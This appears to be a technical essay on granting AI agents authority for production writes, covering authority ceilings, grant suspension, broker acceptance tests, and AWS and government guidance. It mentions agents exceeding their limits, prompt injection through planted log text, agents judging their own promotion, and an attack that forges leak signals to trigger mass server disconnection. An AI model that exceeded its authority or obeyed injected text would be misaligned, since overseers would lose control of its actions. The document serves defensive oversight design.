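An agent starts each new type of task with almost no record. If 29,900 of its 30,000 clean writes were restarts and 100 were firewall changes, the upper bound on its failure rate for firewall changes is 3%.

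An agent's record also can't show how it will respond to an attack that hasn't happened yet. Thirty thousand restarts with logs nobody had tampered with provide almost no evidence about what the agent will do when somebody plants an instruction in a log, so the company has to test that separately by giving the agent hostile text.

### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a way to let an agent earn authority without letting a good record justify everything. When a user grants authority, the grant sets a ceiling that covers everything the agent could ever do under it. The agent starts with part of that authority. The system can reduce the active part at any time, but can expand it only on evidence that the grant specifies. The active authority at time t is

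Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

where Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the authority proposed for the agent, B is the ceiling, and ∩ keeps only what is in both.

Suppose the ceiling for a maintenance agent covers restarts and drains on the web service's nodes. The agent begins with permission to restart nodes and earns permission to drain them through a clean record. Even 30,000 clean drains can't earn it permission to delete the database, because deletion is outside the ceiling and only a new grant from the user can allow it.

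Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can fall outside the ceilings that users have set. Each action's actual effects lie within the effects it requested, the requested effects lie within the active authority, and the active authority lies within the ceiling. The proof requires complete mediation, a monitor that the agent can't change, and limits on delegated authority. It also assumes that actual effects stay within requested effects, which may be the hardest condition to satisfy. If a tool called "restart" also deletes the service's temporary files, including customers' unfinished uploads, its actual effects go beyond the request.

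An agent that runs its own tests and reports that they passed is helping to decide its own promotion. According to Zhang and Zhang, the only security guarantee in that case is the ceiling itself. A company that wants a tighter guarantee needs evidence the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or an engineer's signature.

The grant also lists the changes it can survive. Any other change suspends it before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is well within the ceiling. Six kinds of change can matter:

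- The agent gets a new model, new instructions or an updated memory.
- It gains a tool or credential, or the code behind a tool changes.
- It begins to delegate work to a subagent.
- The task enters a new phase, such as moving from staging to production.
- Text from an outside source, such as a log, becomes a lasting rule that the agent follows.
- Somebody changes the approval policy, the logging or another safeguard.

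Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often such changes occur or how often a harmless one would suspend a grant. Harmless changes could suspend grants often, since an agent that saves notes after every incident changes its memory several times a week. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* suggests a solution in which the agent proposes updates to its memory and skills, but they take effect only after evaluation and expert review and can be rolled back. The company can then review a month's updates together, and the agent's grant stays in force between reviews.

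### Acceptance tests for the write path

The fault tests by He and Yu covered their own research broker, so a company has to run similar tests on the path its agent's writes will take. It can test with a harmless write, such as adding a label to an empty node, and keep everything else as it is in production.

| Test | What the engineer does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expired approval | Presents a valid token one minute after its expiry time | The broker refuses it and obtains no credential. |
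| Altered approval | Changes the node in the request, and then in the token as well | The broker refuses both versions. |
| Unreachable approver | Requests a write while the approver's phone is off | The request goes to a second approver, and the write stays blocked until somebody answers. |
| Failed broker | Shuts down every copy of the broker | No agent can write, and a person can still make an urgent repair. |
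| Timed restore | Announces a simulated data loss without warning the team | The team restores and checks the data within the limit. |

The engineer should inspect the target after each test, because a broker can log a refusal for a request that reached the target by another route.

The failed-broker test also shows whether people can still do the agent's work. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written manual procedures, with copies that don't depend on the agent's infrastructure, and fixed triggers for switching to manual work, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. Staff should talk through the procedures every quarter and carry them out in a test environment twice a year.

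In the restore test, the clock should start when the trigger condition is met. The 40-minute script for the ZIP code migration would exceed its one-hour limit if the team took 22 minutes to reach the engineer and agree on the rollback.

Because the broker's rules are fixed, these tests need far fewer repetitions than a record of the agent's writes would. A single wrong answer is a defect that engineers can find and repair. The results hold only for the configuration tested, so engineers should repeat the tests whenever a role, a policy or the broker's code changes.

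### What AWS and official bodies ask for

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends sorting changes to the agent itself into three tiers, separate from the risk tiers for single writes. A small change in a prompt's wording needs only automated tests. A new tool integration also needs peer review. Raising the agent's autonomy or changing its model needs approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. Moving from approved to unattended writes raises the agent's autonomy, so by this standard at least two people must agree to it. AWS also recommends testing rollback procedures every quarter.

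The same page allows automatic approval of a low-risk change when an approver doesn't respond. That exception should rarely matter, because the lowest tier requires no human approver. A company shouldn't extend the exception to production writes.

The cybersecurity agencies are stricter. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It also warns that attackers can exploit permissions checked only at start-up. TinyFish quotes another passage that puts resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

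In TechInformed's summary, the guidance tells organizations to start with low-risk tasks before expanding autonomy, which would fit the five stages. The directorate's text is narrower because it includes the word "only". Under either reading, an agent could probably restart one of several healthy servers unattended, but it could not change a customer database unattended.

In October 2026 CISA, the NSA and NIST, the US standards institute, published ten practices for handling control incidents, in which an agent exceeds its limits. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include least-privilege access, a way to stop an agent quickly, and a risk assessment before an agent starts or resumes work. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but companies that deploy agents can also use them. They don't count an action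 caused by prompt injection as a control incident, because an attacker instructed it. A company judging an agent's record should still count that action, since the harm to its customers is the same.

| Guidance | Status | Main condition for unattended writes |
|---|---|---|
| AWS on changes to agents | Advice to customers | Several people approve any increase in autonomy. |
| AWS on manual fallback | Advice to customers | Staff can do the work when the agent fails. |
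| Six agencies, May 2026 | Government advice | The task is low-risk and non-sensitive. |
| CISA, NSA and NIST, October 2026 | Voluntary practices | Leadership accepts the assessed risk before work starts or resumes. |

None of these documents is binding, though a contract or a regulator can make their advice compulsory for a particular company. Laws on privacy or critical infrastructure may also apply, whether or not an agent made the change. More specific standards are still in development. NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents in February 2026, and a security chief quoted in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* described the government's efforts as "barely starting".

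### When fewer gates are safer

Waiting for approval can do more harm than a mistaken write. AWS warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, so a gate that is too slow may provide no protection then. The harm from waiting is clearest during an attack. In December 2026 CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, according to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says automated defence may fall behind because attackers can use agents freely, while defenders have to avoid breaking their own systems. The centre advises defenders to identify the lowest-risk actions and automate those first.

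Suppose an agent sees one of several web servers sending customer records to an unknown address, and wants to disconnect it. There is an 80% chance that the leak is real, and a real leak costs $1,000 a minute. Disconnecting a healthy server costs $300. A five-minute review that catches half of all mistakes would save an expected 20% × 50% × $300, or $30, while the delay would cost an expected 80% × 5 × $1,000, or $4,000. Even if only one alarm in 20 were real, the delay would cost $250 and the review would save about $143.

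The case for letting this agent disconnect servers unattended depends on its mistakes doing little harm, because it has almost no record of stopping real attacks. An attacker could make those mistakes do serious harm by forging signs of a leak on every server until the agent had disconnected them all. The broker should therefore let the agent disconnect only one server at a time, keep enough servers running to carry the traffic, and reconnect a server after 30 minutes unless an engineer extends the isolation. If the leak is real, an engineer has to respond to the alert before those 30 minutes are up.

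Removing the human approval saves five minutes. Based on He and Yu's measurements on AWS, also removing the broker's automated checks would save about another 0.14 seconds.
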